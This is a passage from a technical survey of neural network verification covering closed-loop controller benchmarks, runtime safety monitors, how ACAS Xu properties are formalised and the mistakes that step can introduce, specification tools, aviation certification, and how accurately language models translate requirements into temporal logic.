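| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller (4) | violated | violated | violated | – |
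| Airplane (12) | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Attitude control (6) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor drone (12) | 33 | 3,466 | undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training (4) | 412 | 135 | undecided | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training (4) | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Pole on a cart (4) | 227, smaller initial set | undecided | – | – |

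CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach have largely separate code, so their agreement on a verdict is fairly good evidence for it. As in ordinary network verification, "violated" verdicts are easier to trust than "verified" ones, but they are harder to check here because a simulated run contains numerical errors. CORA and JuliaReach therefore enclose the unsafe run in sets to confirm that it leaves the safe region.

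The controllers are tiny by the standards of VNN-COMP, with no more than a thousand neurons each, but closed loops are harder to verify because the error in each step's bounds enlarges the input set for the next step. The controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps. CORA proved the property only after shrinking the range of each of the four initial values to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach verified the drone system only after shrinking each of six initial ranges by a factor of 100.

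Spacecraft docking remains unsolved, as it was in 2025. The physics and the controller are fairly simple, but the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification. Simulations of the controller look safe, but the sets CORA computes grow too large to be useful.

The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster. Robust training looks promising, since CORA verified the robustly trained navigation controller about 180 times faster than the ordinary one. Verification may therefore remain feasible for controllers designed with it in mind, even if it is not feasible for larger ordinary ones.

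Closed-loop verification has no counterpart to VNN-LIB, so the competition still describes its properties in plain text, which can confuse even experts. For example, the report's table lists immrax's result for attitude control as a violation, while the text says that immrax verified the benchmark.

The properties the tools proved for all initial states cover short periods of one to 20 seconds. For the aircraft-advice benchmark, the tools also analyzed only two fixed pilot behaviors. A pilot who switches between accelerations might do worse than one who always moves closer, because each choice affects the later advice.

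### Checking the conditions at run time

If the whole state space is too large to verify in advance, a monitor can check the relevant part while the system runs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built such a monitor for neural barrier functions. At each step, it computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. If the region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks whether the barrier conditions hold on the nearby part of the boundary. If the conditions fail, the monitor switches to a backup controller.

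This saves much work because a single run visits very little of the state space. A six-dimensional grid with 100 points per dimension has a trillion points, while the path of one run may need only about 100.

The monitor's checks have to leave the backup enough time to act. If the monitor observes the system every τ seconds and the backup needs h seconds, each check has to cover the next 2τ + h seconds and finish within τ seconds. For example, if a car needs three seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, each check has to cover the next 3.2 seconds.

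Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another one, with six state variables and a new control action every 0.1 seconds. A verifier that checked the whole state space in advance took 50 and 253 seconds for two small barrier networks and timed out on a larger one after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. With the larger network, it raised an alarm in five of 323 runs when it predicted four seconds ahead and in 164 when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. Some of these alarms may have been false, because the predicted region also contains states that the satellite would never have reached.

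Run-time checking can therefore make up for a barrier function that is wrong in places or that nobody could verify in advance. It can also work with an unknown controller, because the monitor needs only the limits on the control values. It still needs a reliable backup, and Henzinger and colleagues warn that the backup may act too late if the system is already close to the boundary.

The monitor cannot make up for a wrong model, because it uses the same model to predict the next states. In the lane example, a monitor that assumes |d| ≤ 0.1 predicts that a vehicle at x = 0.95 will be no further out than 0.955 after one step. If d is actually 0.2, the vehicle reaches 1.055 without the monitor raising an alarm.

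A monitor that compares each prediction with what happened would do better. Suppose the vehicle starts at 0.5 in a steady wind of 0.2. After one step it is at 0.65, above the model's maximum of 0.55, so the monitor detects that the assumption is false. Without intervention, the vehicle would pass 1 on the fourth step. Whether the warning helps depends on the backup. If the steering is limited to |u| ≤ 1, the vehicle still drifts outwards by 0.1 per step under full steering and passes 1 only one step later. A backup that can steer twice as hard can hold the vehicle at 0.65.

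## How experts turn a safety sentence into a formula

Verifiers, proof checkers and monitors all start from a formula that somebody has written. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, is a good example of how people write one, because its requirements are public as both sentences and formulas.

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft on how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. The original design looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Engineers worried that this was too much for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both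 aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated ten properties of these networks and tried to prove them with their verifier.

| Property | Requirement in words | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 hold, 4 undecided |
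| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 fail |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds |
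| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds |

### What "distant" and "much slower" mean

For property 1, the experts turned the sentence into three conditions on the inputs and one on the output:

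- the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet;
- the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more;
- the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less;
- the score for "clear of conflict" is then at most 1,500.

The intruder can lie in any direction and have any heading.

"Distant" therefore means at least 17 kilometres. Two aircraft 17 kilometres apart, flying straight at each other at the highest speeds the formula allows, would meet in about 44 seconds. "Much slower" becomes two separate limits. The own aircraft must fly slightly faster than sound travels at sea level, and the intruder no faster than a car in town. An intruder at 100 feet per second is also much slower than an aircraft at 1,100, but the formula doesn't cover that pair. Property 1 covers about one in 5,000 of the combinations of distance and speed within the full ranges that property 7 uses.

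Someone who saw only the sentence for Property 6 and the verdict would greatly overestimate what the 50-hour proof covers. The sentence's only condition is that the intruder is sufficiently far away. The formula also requires the intruder to be at least 40 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead. In addition, the intruder's heading must be within 0.3 degrees of the opposite of the own aircraft's heading, a condition that fewer than one heading in 1,000 meets.

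The experts also gave similar words different meanings. "Distant" starts at 55,948 feet in property 1, "far away" at 36,000 feet in property 10, and "sufficiently far away" at 12,000 feet in property 6. There may be good reasons, since the situations differ, but a reader can't work out the numbers from the words.

The limit of 1,500 is the hardest number to interpret. Katz and colleagues call it "a certain fixed threshold" and do not explain it. The network may advise a turn even if the score stays below 1,500, because a turn may have a lower score.

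### From feet to network inputs

The networks do not take feet or radians. The surrounding program first rescales each measurement:

network input = (measurement − mean) / range.

The distance has a mean of 19,791.091 feet and a range of 60,261 feet, so 55,947.691 feet becomes exactly 0.6. CAISAR is a platform that can pass one specification to several verifiers. Its tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* states property 1 on the rescaled values.

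| Quantity | In physical units | As the network sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft | 0.6 to 0.6799 |
| Direction and heading | any angle | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 60 ft/s | −0.5 to −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 | at most 3.9911 |

All three limits from the sentence are round numbers on the network's scale, so the experts probably chose them on that scale and converted them to feet afterwards. In that case, they first defined "distant" as 0.6, which a pilot would not recognize as a distance.

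An error in this step can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement:

- Suppose the engineer rescales the inputs but leaves the output limit at 1,500. That is about 376 times the correct limit of 3.9911. The verifier will almost certainly return UNSAT, and the theorem will be true and useless.
- Suppose the engineer leaves the distance in feet but also restricts every input to the network's normal range. No input can be both above 55,947 and below 0.68. The verifier correctly returns UNSAT, because an empty set contains no counterexample.
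- Suppose the engineer divides by the wrong range. The tutorial for Vehicle, a specification language, divides the own speed by 1,200, although CAISAR's figures imply 1,100. With this mistake, a query meant for speeds from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second would really test 1,104 to 1,154. It would miss five-sixths of the intended speeds.
- Suppose the engineer swaps the two speeds. The query then concerns a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder, which is a different and probably more dangerous situation.

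Mislabelled units don't change the query, but they mislead people who read it. Comments in the Vehicle tutorial give the distance in metres, while Katz and colleagues use feet. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. Someone who trusted the comments would think the proof applies at about a mile, when it applies at about a third of that distance.

An engineer can also choose the wrong network file. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, describes the two numbers in each file name as the time index followed by the index of the previous advice, but its own example reverses them. Under the stated rule, the file numbered 3 and 2 would be for five seconds and a previous weak left turn, whereas the example says it is for one second and a previous weak right turn. An engineer who followed the rule could prove a property of the wrong network without noticing.

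A proof certificate would not expose any of these mistakes, because the checker takes the query as given.

### From a property to a search for counterexamples

Property 1 is a claim about all inputs in the set C, but a verifier looks for one input that breaks it. The engineer therefore has to change

for all x in C, score(x) ≤ 3.9911

into the question

is there an x in C with score(x) > 3.9911?

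The engineer reverses only the output condition and leaves the input conditions unchanged. If the engineer forgets to reverse it, the verifier searches for an input that *satisfies* the property. UNSAT then means that the network breaks the property at every input in C, and a reader who takes UNSAT as proof of safety will approve that network.

The direction of the inequality also depends on the software. In one of its ACAS Xu examples, MathWorks multiplies the network's output by −1, so the best advice has the highest score. If an engineer copies an output condition from another tool without reversing the inequality, the query bounds the score from the wrong side.

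Formulas for properties that compare several scores need "and" or "or". Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score. A counterexample is an input for which at least one of the other four scores is as low or lower, so the engineer must join four conditions with "or". If they use "and" instead, UNSAT proves only that "strong right" never has the highest (worst) score. The same mistake in a robustness query about ten kinds of object would prove only that the correct label never ranks last.

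Ties are a subtler problem. CAISAR's tutorial explains property 3 as requiring the score for "clear of conflict" to be greater than or equal to at least one other score, but the code that follows requires it to be strictly greater. If "clear of conflict" ties for the lowest score, the property therefore holds as explained but fails as coded. Exact ties are rare, but when one occurs, code outside the network determines which advice the aircraft gets.

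Engineers also have to know which advice each output represents. "Strong left" comes fifth in Katz and colleagues' main list of advice, third in CAISAR's and fourth in Vehicle's. Using the wrong list for property 9 would produce a formula about a different turn. Property 1 isn't affected, because "clear of conflict" comes first in all three lists.

### "The same object" as a box of pixels

Distance and speed are already numbers, but "the camera still shows the same stop sign" has no numerical form. Local robustness replaces this condition with a small limit on how much each pixel can change. Cordeiro and colleagues call robustness a geometric property because its definition doesn't depend on what the data mean.

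The box of allowed pixel values leaves out many images that plainly show the same object. If a sign with a sharp black-and-white edge moves by one pixel, some pixels change from black to white. Few people would notice the shift, but proofs for the vision transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP would not cover it, because the benchmark lets each colour value change by only 1/255 of its range.

If the box is too large, no network can be robust around every image. When every pixel can change by half its range, a uniform grey image lies in the box around every photograph. A network that was robust around both a stop sign and a speed limit sign would have to give that grey image two labels. The right size is somewhere in between, and it differs from image to image.

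Katz and colleagues had the same difficulty with ACAS Xu. They tested one network's robustness around five arbitrary inputs. Two failed when each value could change by 0.05, while the other three passed at 0.1. The researchers concluded that people would have to set acceptable limits individually. The limits are also hard to interpret. If they apply to the rescaled inputs, as seems likely, a limit of 0.1 allows changes of about 6,000 feet in distance, 36 degrees in direction and 110 feet per second in the aircraft's own speed, and nothing about collision avoidance makes these changes equivalent.

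Some benchmarks start from a change in the world instead. MetaRoom, which Ladner and colleagues describe among the VNN-COMP benchmarks, models a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. Its designers use a dense three-dimensional map of the room to find the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, and these ranges form the box. This is closer to what people care about, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The box also lets every pixel vary independently, so it includes images that no camera position would produce.

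Another approach uses a second network to interpret the first one's output. In a benchmark about road images, one network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the request. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but not that the picture contains a car at that distance, because both networks could be wrong in the same way.

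### Paraphrases as a box of embeddings

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change, so the safeNLP benchmark, by Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and two colleagues, uses sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.

One of its two data sets is about people asking a chatbot whether it is human. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, so a filter that misses such a question could lead to an unlawful answer. The other data set is about medical questions. The researchers build each query in five steps:

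1. They take a sentence that the filter should recognise.
2. They make variants by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rewrite the sentence.
3. They compute an embedding for each variant. In this benchmark, it has 30 numbers.
4. They find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
5. They ask a verifier to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

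The box contains every variant the researchers generated, but a new paraphrase is covered only if all 30 of its numbers fall inside. A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose that the n variants and the new paraphrase come from the same distribution, and that the 30 numbers are independent. For any one number, the new paraphrase is equally likely to take each place in the ranking of n + 1 values, so it avoids both extremes with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). The chance that it lies in the box is then

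((n − 1)/(n + 1))^30.

If each embedding has 30 independent numbers, the chance that a box around the generated variants of a question contains another variant from the same generator is 0.2% with 10 variants, 55% with 100 and 94% with 1,000. The numbers in real embeddings are correlated, which would make the coverage better. But people also phrase questions in ways the generator never would, such as in slang or a mixture of languages, and the box may miss these however many variants the researchers add.

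The box also contains points far from any of the variants. In two dimensions, the smallest box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) includes (1, 0), which is not close to either. A 30-dimensional box has more than a billion such corners. If a sentence with a different meaning has its embedding inside the box, an UNSAT verdict guarantees that the classifier gets that sentence wrong. For the chatbot question, this error does little harm, because the chatbot only discloses unnecessarily that it is a machine, but a mistake about a medical question could matter more.

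Counterexamples are hard to interpret because each one is a list of 30 numbers, and most points in the box probably don't correspond to any sentence a user could type.

Another weakness of the formula is that every query requires the same label, so a classifier that gave this label to every input would satisfy all 1,080 queries. The proofs are therefore only useful together with ordinary tests of accuracy. They also depend on the assumption that the variants preserve the meaning, which for the rewritten sentences means trusting Vicuna.

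### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can catch

Better specification languages can prevent some of these mistakes. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the inputs are called X0, X1 and so on, and the outputs Y0, Y1 and so on. In version 2.0, Daggitt and colleagues gave the language a precise definition and removed the limit of one network with one input and one output per query.

That limit restricted which requirements people could verify. Monotonicity, for instance, means that raising one input never lowers the output, and stating it for all inputs requires two copies of the same network. Engineers used to merge the copies into one large file, so the file they verified was no longer the one they deployed. In version 2.0, they can declare two networks and mark them as equal, which lets the verifier reuse results about one copy for the other. They can also mark two networks as having the same structure but different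 weights, which helps them check that retraining has not changed the behaviour too much.

A query now has to declare the shape and number type of each input and output, so a program can reject a query that refers to a sixth input of a five-input network or compares a 32-bit number with a 64-bit one. An author who chooses the special type for real numbers explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be false for the running network. The difference between real and floating-point arithmetic remains, but readers can at least see from the query that the verifier was allowed to ignore it.

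Most of the errors in the ACAS Xu example would still pass the type checker. The type system has no units, so it cannot distinguish feet from metres. It also cannot detect swapped speeds, because both are numbers of the same type. The query deliberately does not name a network file, so engineers can reuse it when they export the network again, but they can also attach the wrong file if its shape fits. A query is still a search for a counterexample, so a person or another program has to negate the safety property.

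All 24 regular benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version in the new language. The extended track, which contains benchmarks that fewer teams voted for, had four that exist only in version 2.0. One of them tests monotonicity on ACAS Xu networks.

### Vehicle and the gap between problem and network

Vehicle addresses the rescaling problem. Its designers use "embedding gap" to mean the difference between the terms of a problem and the numbers a network receives. The engineer writes the rescaling once, as a function, then states the property in physical units and refers to inputs by names such as "distanceToIntruder". Vehicle translates this specification into a query for the verifier Marabou, handles the negation, and converts any counterexample back into physical units.

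A domain expert can review such a specification without knowing that 55,947.691 feet corresponds to 0.6. Vehicle can also export the verified property to the proof assistant Agda for use in a proof about the surrounding program. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, CAISAR works with far more verifiers, but Vehicle is the only language so far that supports the rescaling.

The rescaling function still has to be right, and the one in the tutorial contains an error. In the worked example, Vehicle finds a counterexample to property 3 with an own speed of 980 feet per second, the lowest the property allows. But the function divides by 1,200 instead of 1,100, so the network receives the value for 952.5 feet per second, which is below the property's range. The example also uses a network that Katz and colleagues had exempted from property 3. That network applies when the aircraft have 60 seconds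 left before they lose vertical separation, when "clear of conflict" may be reasonable advice. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with the network.

This mistake was relatively harmless because it caused a false alarm, which an engineer would investigate. The same function could just as easily produce a false UNSAT verdict that nobody would recheck. But a reviewer can compare this one short function with the training code, whereas the same error in a hand-written query would be hard to spot among the numbers.

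### FRET and requirements about time

NASA designed FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, to make the first step from sentence to formula depend less on who does it. The user writes requirements in a restricted form of English, with fields for the scope, condition, component, timing and required response. FRET gives each combination of these fields a fixed meaning in temporal logic and shows the user an explanation and a diagram of that meaning.

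Property 1 shows why a fixed meaning matters. An engineer might write "when the intruder is distant and much slower, the network shall immediately satisfy score ≤ 1500". In FRET, "when" means the moment the condition becomes true, so this requirement applies only at that moment. Replacing "immediately" with "always" makes it too strong, because the limit then still applies after the intruder has come close. To express property 1, the engineer has to put the condition inside the response: the network shall always satisfy "if the intruder is distant and much slower, then score ≤ 1500". All three sentences sound reasonable in English, but an engineer who sees the diagrams has a good chance of noticing the difference.

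FRET doesn't supply the numbers, however, so someone still has to decide what "distant" means. FRET would accept 559 feet as readily as 55,947. It was also designed for requirements on systems that run over time, and it is less useful for a statement such as "the picture shows the same object".

### An industrial case from aviation

In an April 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could support the approval of learned components. Their example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor readings. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they are worn instead of on a fixed schedule.

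Collins Aerospace also supplied a VNN-COMP benchmark for this application, with three types of property:

- Robustness means that the estimate changes little when some readings change. The benchmark alters between 2 and 16 readings by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift. The shifts are between 5% and 20% of a given reading.
- "If-then" properties require the estimate to stay in an expected range when the readings are in certain ranges.

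Of these, monotonicity is the most convincing translation of engineering knowledge. If the readings show more damage, the estimate of the part's remaining life should not rise, and an engineer can defend this rule without choosing an arbitrary size of change. But the benchmark's monotonicity properties are local, and a local formula can be weaker than the rule. Suppose the network estimates 100 hours of remaining life at the original reading, 60 hours after a 10% shift and 90 hours after a 20% shift. A formula that compares the estimate at each shifted reading only with the original estimate would accept this, although the estimate rises by 30 hours as the damage gets worse.

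The robustness properties are more open to interpretation. A 40% change in a reading could be sensor noise, in which case the estimate should stay the same, or real damage, in which case it should fall. The right formula depends on the sensor and the part, so a verification expert cannot choose it alone.

In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the component is meant to work. This definition gives the ranges in a formula an official source. If the domain includes intruders at 20,000 feet, for example, a reviewer can see that property 1 doesn't cover them. The applicant still has to justify the domain's boundaries and show that the list of properties is adequate within it.

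### What remains a matter of judgement

Experts also have to decide what to do when a property fails. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They report that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 failed on the one network tested, and they planned to retrain it. The experts decided that the formula was wrong in the first case and the network in the second. Both decisions may be right, but the result was SAT each time, which doesn't show whether to change the formula or the network.

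Experts also use judgement when they choose which networks a property covers. Katz and colleagues left some networks out of properties 2, 3 and 4. Following later work by the same researchers, VNN-COMP now checks these properties on all 45 networks, which adds 15 queries that the original definitions excluded. A violation in one of the 15 might be a fault, or it might be why Katz and colleagues excluded that query.

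Some numbers in published specifications are chosen for reasons unrelated to safety. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that help run a power grid. Its designers adjusted the size of the disturbance and the permitted violation according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This suits a competition, but a grid operator cannot learn from an UNSAT verdict on such a query whether the permitted violation is tolerable.

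Experts can reduce the guesswork by deriving the formula from a requirement on the whole system. Komendantskaya gives the example of a car following another that drives at constant speed. If the rear car closes the gap at speed v and brakes at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing. The network therefore has to brake at rate B or harder whenever the gap is larger than this, and a short proof shows that the cars then never touch. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 40 metres. Anyone can check that number, unlike the 1,500 in property 1. Experts still have to judge whether B is realistic on a wet road and whether the front car might brake too.

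Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties is about a single piece of advice, and none requires that the aircraft do not collide. The experts had to judge that together the properties described good behaviour. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed the networks in a closed loop with the moving aircraft and found the system unsafe.

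## Machine translation of requirements and tests of what a formula means

Unlike the ACAS Xu properties, requirements on a whole system usually involve time. They state what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and how soon. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic. Language models can now translate ordinary sentences into it, which could make formal specifications much easier to write, but someone still has to check whether the formula means what the sentence's author meant.

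### One sentence, three formulas

Take the requirement "the vehicle shall stop when a pedestrian is detected". Let p mean that the vehicle's software detects a pedestrian, and s that the vehicle is standing still. A run is a sequence of states, here one per second, each of which records whether p and s are true. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a widely used version, adds four operators to "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (→):

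- G φ: φ holds now and at every later moment ("always");
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later moment ("eventually");
- X φ: φ holds at the next moment;
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that ("until").

At least three formulas are reasonable translations of the sentence.

| Reading | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | G(p → s) | The vehicle is standing still whenever it detects a pedestrian |
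| Eventual | G(p → F s) | After every detection, the vehicle stops at some point |
| Three-second | G(p → F≤3 s) | The vehicle stops within three seconds of every detection |

The time limit in F≤3 s comes from extensions of LTL, but with one state per second, the formula is just shorthand for "s holds now or in one of the next three states".

If the vehicle detects a pedestrian only at second 0 and stands still only at second 10, the run satisfies the eventual reading and violates the other two.

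Each reading has a problem. The immediate one requires a moving vehicle to stop instantly, which is impossible, so a verifier would find a counterexample for any car that detects a pedestrian while driving. The eventual one allows a vehicle to drive on for an hour and then park, and no finite test can show a violation, because the vehicle might still stop later. Under the three-second reading, a vehicle that faces a pedestrian for a whole minute can comply by halting briefly every three seconds and driving on in between. The three-second limit is also somebody's choice, and whether a car can meet it depends on its speed. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h and 5.6 seconds from 100 km/h.

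All three formulas also depend on p, which means that a pedestrian is detected, not that one is present. If the camera misses every pedestrian, p is never true, and the vehicle satisfies all three formulas without ever braking.

### How language models translate

The simplest method is to give a language model the sentence, perhaps with a few solved examples, and ask for a formula. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues tested this in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) on 1,475 formulas, most of which a program had generated at random. Fixed rules turned each formula into stiff English and three language models paraphrased the result, which gave 5,900 sentences. A translation counted as correct if exactly the same runs satisfied it and the original formula, which software can check. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but sentence length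 by itself made little difference. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced abstract names such as "prop_1" with instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions.

Real requirements are usually less intricate but vaguer. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from published requirements documents, had six models translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Every translation of two of the requirements was correct, but only 17% were correct for a rule that allows manual override except under two special conditions. A typical wrong formula required override to be available when neither condition applied but didn't forbid it when one did, so a system that always allows override would satisfy the formula.

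Another approach has the model fill in an intermediate structure. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, found that GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic facts in a set of spacecraft requirements but combined them correctly in only 49 of 112 cases. In their system, Req2LTL, the model breaks each requirement into a tree called OnionL, which separates scopes ("in valid mode"), relations ("if", "until") and basic facts ("the temperature exceeds 50"). A rule-based program then converts the tree into a formula. Req2LTL doubled GPT-4o's accuracy, but most of the gain disappeared when the model had to build the tree in one step instead of working inwards from the outermost layer.

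LTLGuard, by Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), translates requirements into temporal logic for organisations that cannot send them to an outside company because they are confidential. It combines small open models, which are weaker at temporal logic, with symbolic tools. A search finds similar solved examples, a grammar blocks any next word that would make the formula malformed, and a solver looks for contradictions between requirements. The smaller models improved most. On a set of 70 requirements, Mistral-7B went from 7% to 40% correct, while Qwen2.5-14B, the best of the four models tested, went from 69% to 79%.

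In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) compare translations of the same sentence to find where they disagree. Two models each translate the sentence into a formula twice, once with little randomness and once with more. Software converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the formula. Subtracting one automaton from another leaves the runs that satisfy one formula but not the other. A language model judges whether examples of these runs fit the sentence, and the two translating models revise their formulas until the formulas roughly agree.

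An older tool, nl2spec from 2023, relied on users to correct its translations. It showed which part of the sentence had become each part of the formula, so a user could correct one part without rewriting the whole. Andresel and colleagues cite its results on 36 hard sentences, where user corrections raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex model from 44% to 86%.

| Study | Requirements | Models | How correctness was judged | Correct |
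|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 generated sentences | Claude Opus 4.7; GPT-5.5 | Equivalence to the original formula | 69%; 67% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Robot instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | Equivalence to the original formula | 48% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 from real documents | GPT 5.2; Gemini 3 Pro Preview; Claude Opus 4.5; Gemini 2.5 Flash; Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B; GPT 5-mini | Human judgement of the meaning | 83%; 81%; 75%; 73%; 69%; 63% |
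| Ma and colleagues | 112 from two spacecraft systems | GPT-4o; DeepSeek-V3 | Two experts compared it with a reference | Alone 44%; 35%. With OnionL 88%; 87% |
| Andresel and colleagues | The 36 hard sentences from nl2spec | Qwen2.5-14B | Match with one expert's reading | 50%, or 75% with similar examples in the store |
| Saha and colleagues | Four older benchmarks, cleaned | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 together | Equivalence to a reference | 76% to 94% |

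The newest models in these tests are no longer the strongest available. Current ones would probably do better, especially on long formulas with only one sensible translation. It's less clear that they would do much better on sentences with several reasonable meanings, because the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them.

### Why a high score can mislead

Some papers emphasise how many of their formulas are well formed, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced correct syntax 93.7% of the time and the intended meaning 27.8% of the time. It still beat the older models in the comparison, including GPT-4o. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds the same gap across the field and reports no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. The danger is that a verifier can approve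 a system because it satisfies a wrong formula. In the robot experiment by Bayat and colleagues, software could build a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements it supported, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. Given a wrong formula, the same software would presumably have built a controller that satisfied that too.

Scores also depend on how much the test resembles the examples a system has seen. In one benchmark that Saha and colleagues examined, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training set. Andresel and colleagues found that 15 of the 36 hard sentences had the same structure as one in their own store of examples. When they removed the overlapping examples, accuracy fell from 75% to 50%.

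Even a fair score measures only agreement with a reference formula, which is an expert's reading of the requirement. One of the spacecraft requirements states that in a certain navigation mode "the output will be set to" one of four computations. GPT-4o's formula required this whenever the mode was on. The reference formula requires it only eventually, and Ma and colleagues counted GPT-4o's answer as wrong because the system may need time to choose. The pedestrian sentence has the same immediate and eventual readings. Engineers who know the spacecraft may well be right that it needs time, but the reference formula would also accept an output that comes hours late.

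Another of their references looks too strict. The requirement says that while the spacecraft uses two navigation modules, it shall average their angles "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference translates "unless" as U, but U also requires the second condition to occur eventually. A flight on which both modules keep working and GPS never returns would therefore violate the formula, although it seems to comply with the sentence. GPT-4o's formula allows that flight, and Ma and colleagues counted that formula as an error too.

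Two annotators translated each requirement independently, the team discussed any differences, and a senior engineer reviewed the result, which is more care than most teams take. The team also left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within 5 seconds, because it considered them beyond the scope of LTL. The test would therefore not have included the three-second pedestrian requirement.

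Reviews of reference specifications for computer programs suggest that errors are common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had AI agents audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 specifications that people had written in Lean. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 13 more cases, the description allowed another valid reading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification that the audit judged valid for 159 of the 161 problems, but one that matched the reference for only 67, so a low score can also mislead. Other collections have fewer errors. A human review for *AuXSpec* (2026) confirmed errors in 22 of 300 reference problems. The reviewer had missed one of the 22, which was found only when someone tried to prove the program correct.

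Most benchmarks are also much easier than real rules. Saha and colleagues compared a benchmark whose entries average 9 words with sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. They produced four translations of each text, and all four had the same meaning for 87% of the benchmark entries but only 25% of the law's sections.

### How well people read formulas

An obvious safeguard is to have a person read the formula before a verifier uses it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well this works with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to temporal logic. They had to decide whether all plans that satisfied the specification would win the game, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy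 it.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three answers. They tended to approve specifications, and were mostly right about valid ones but mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether or not they were right. Participants liked a version of the formulas in English words, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate.

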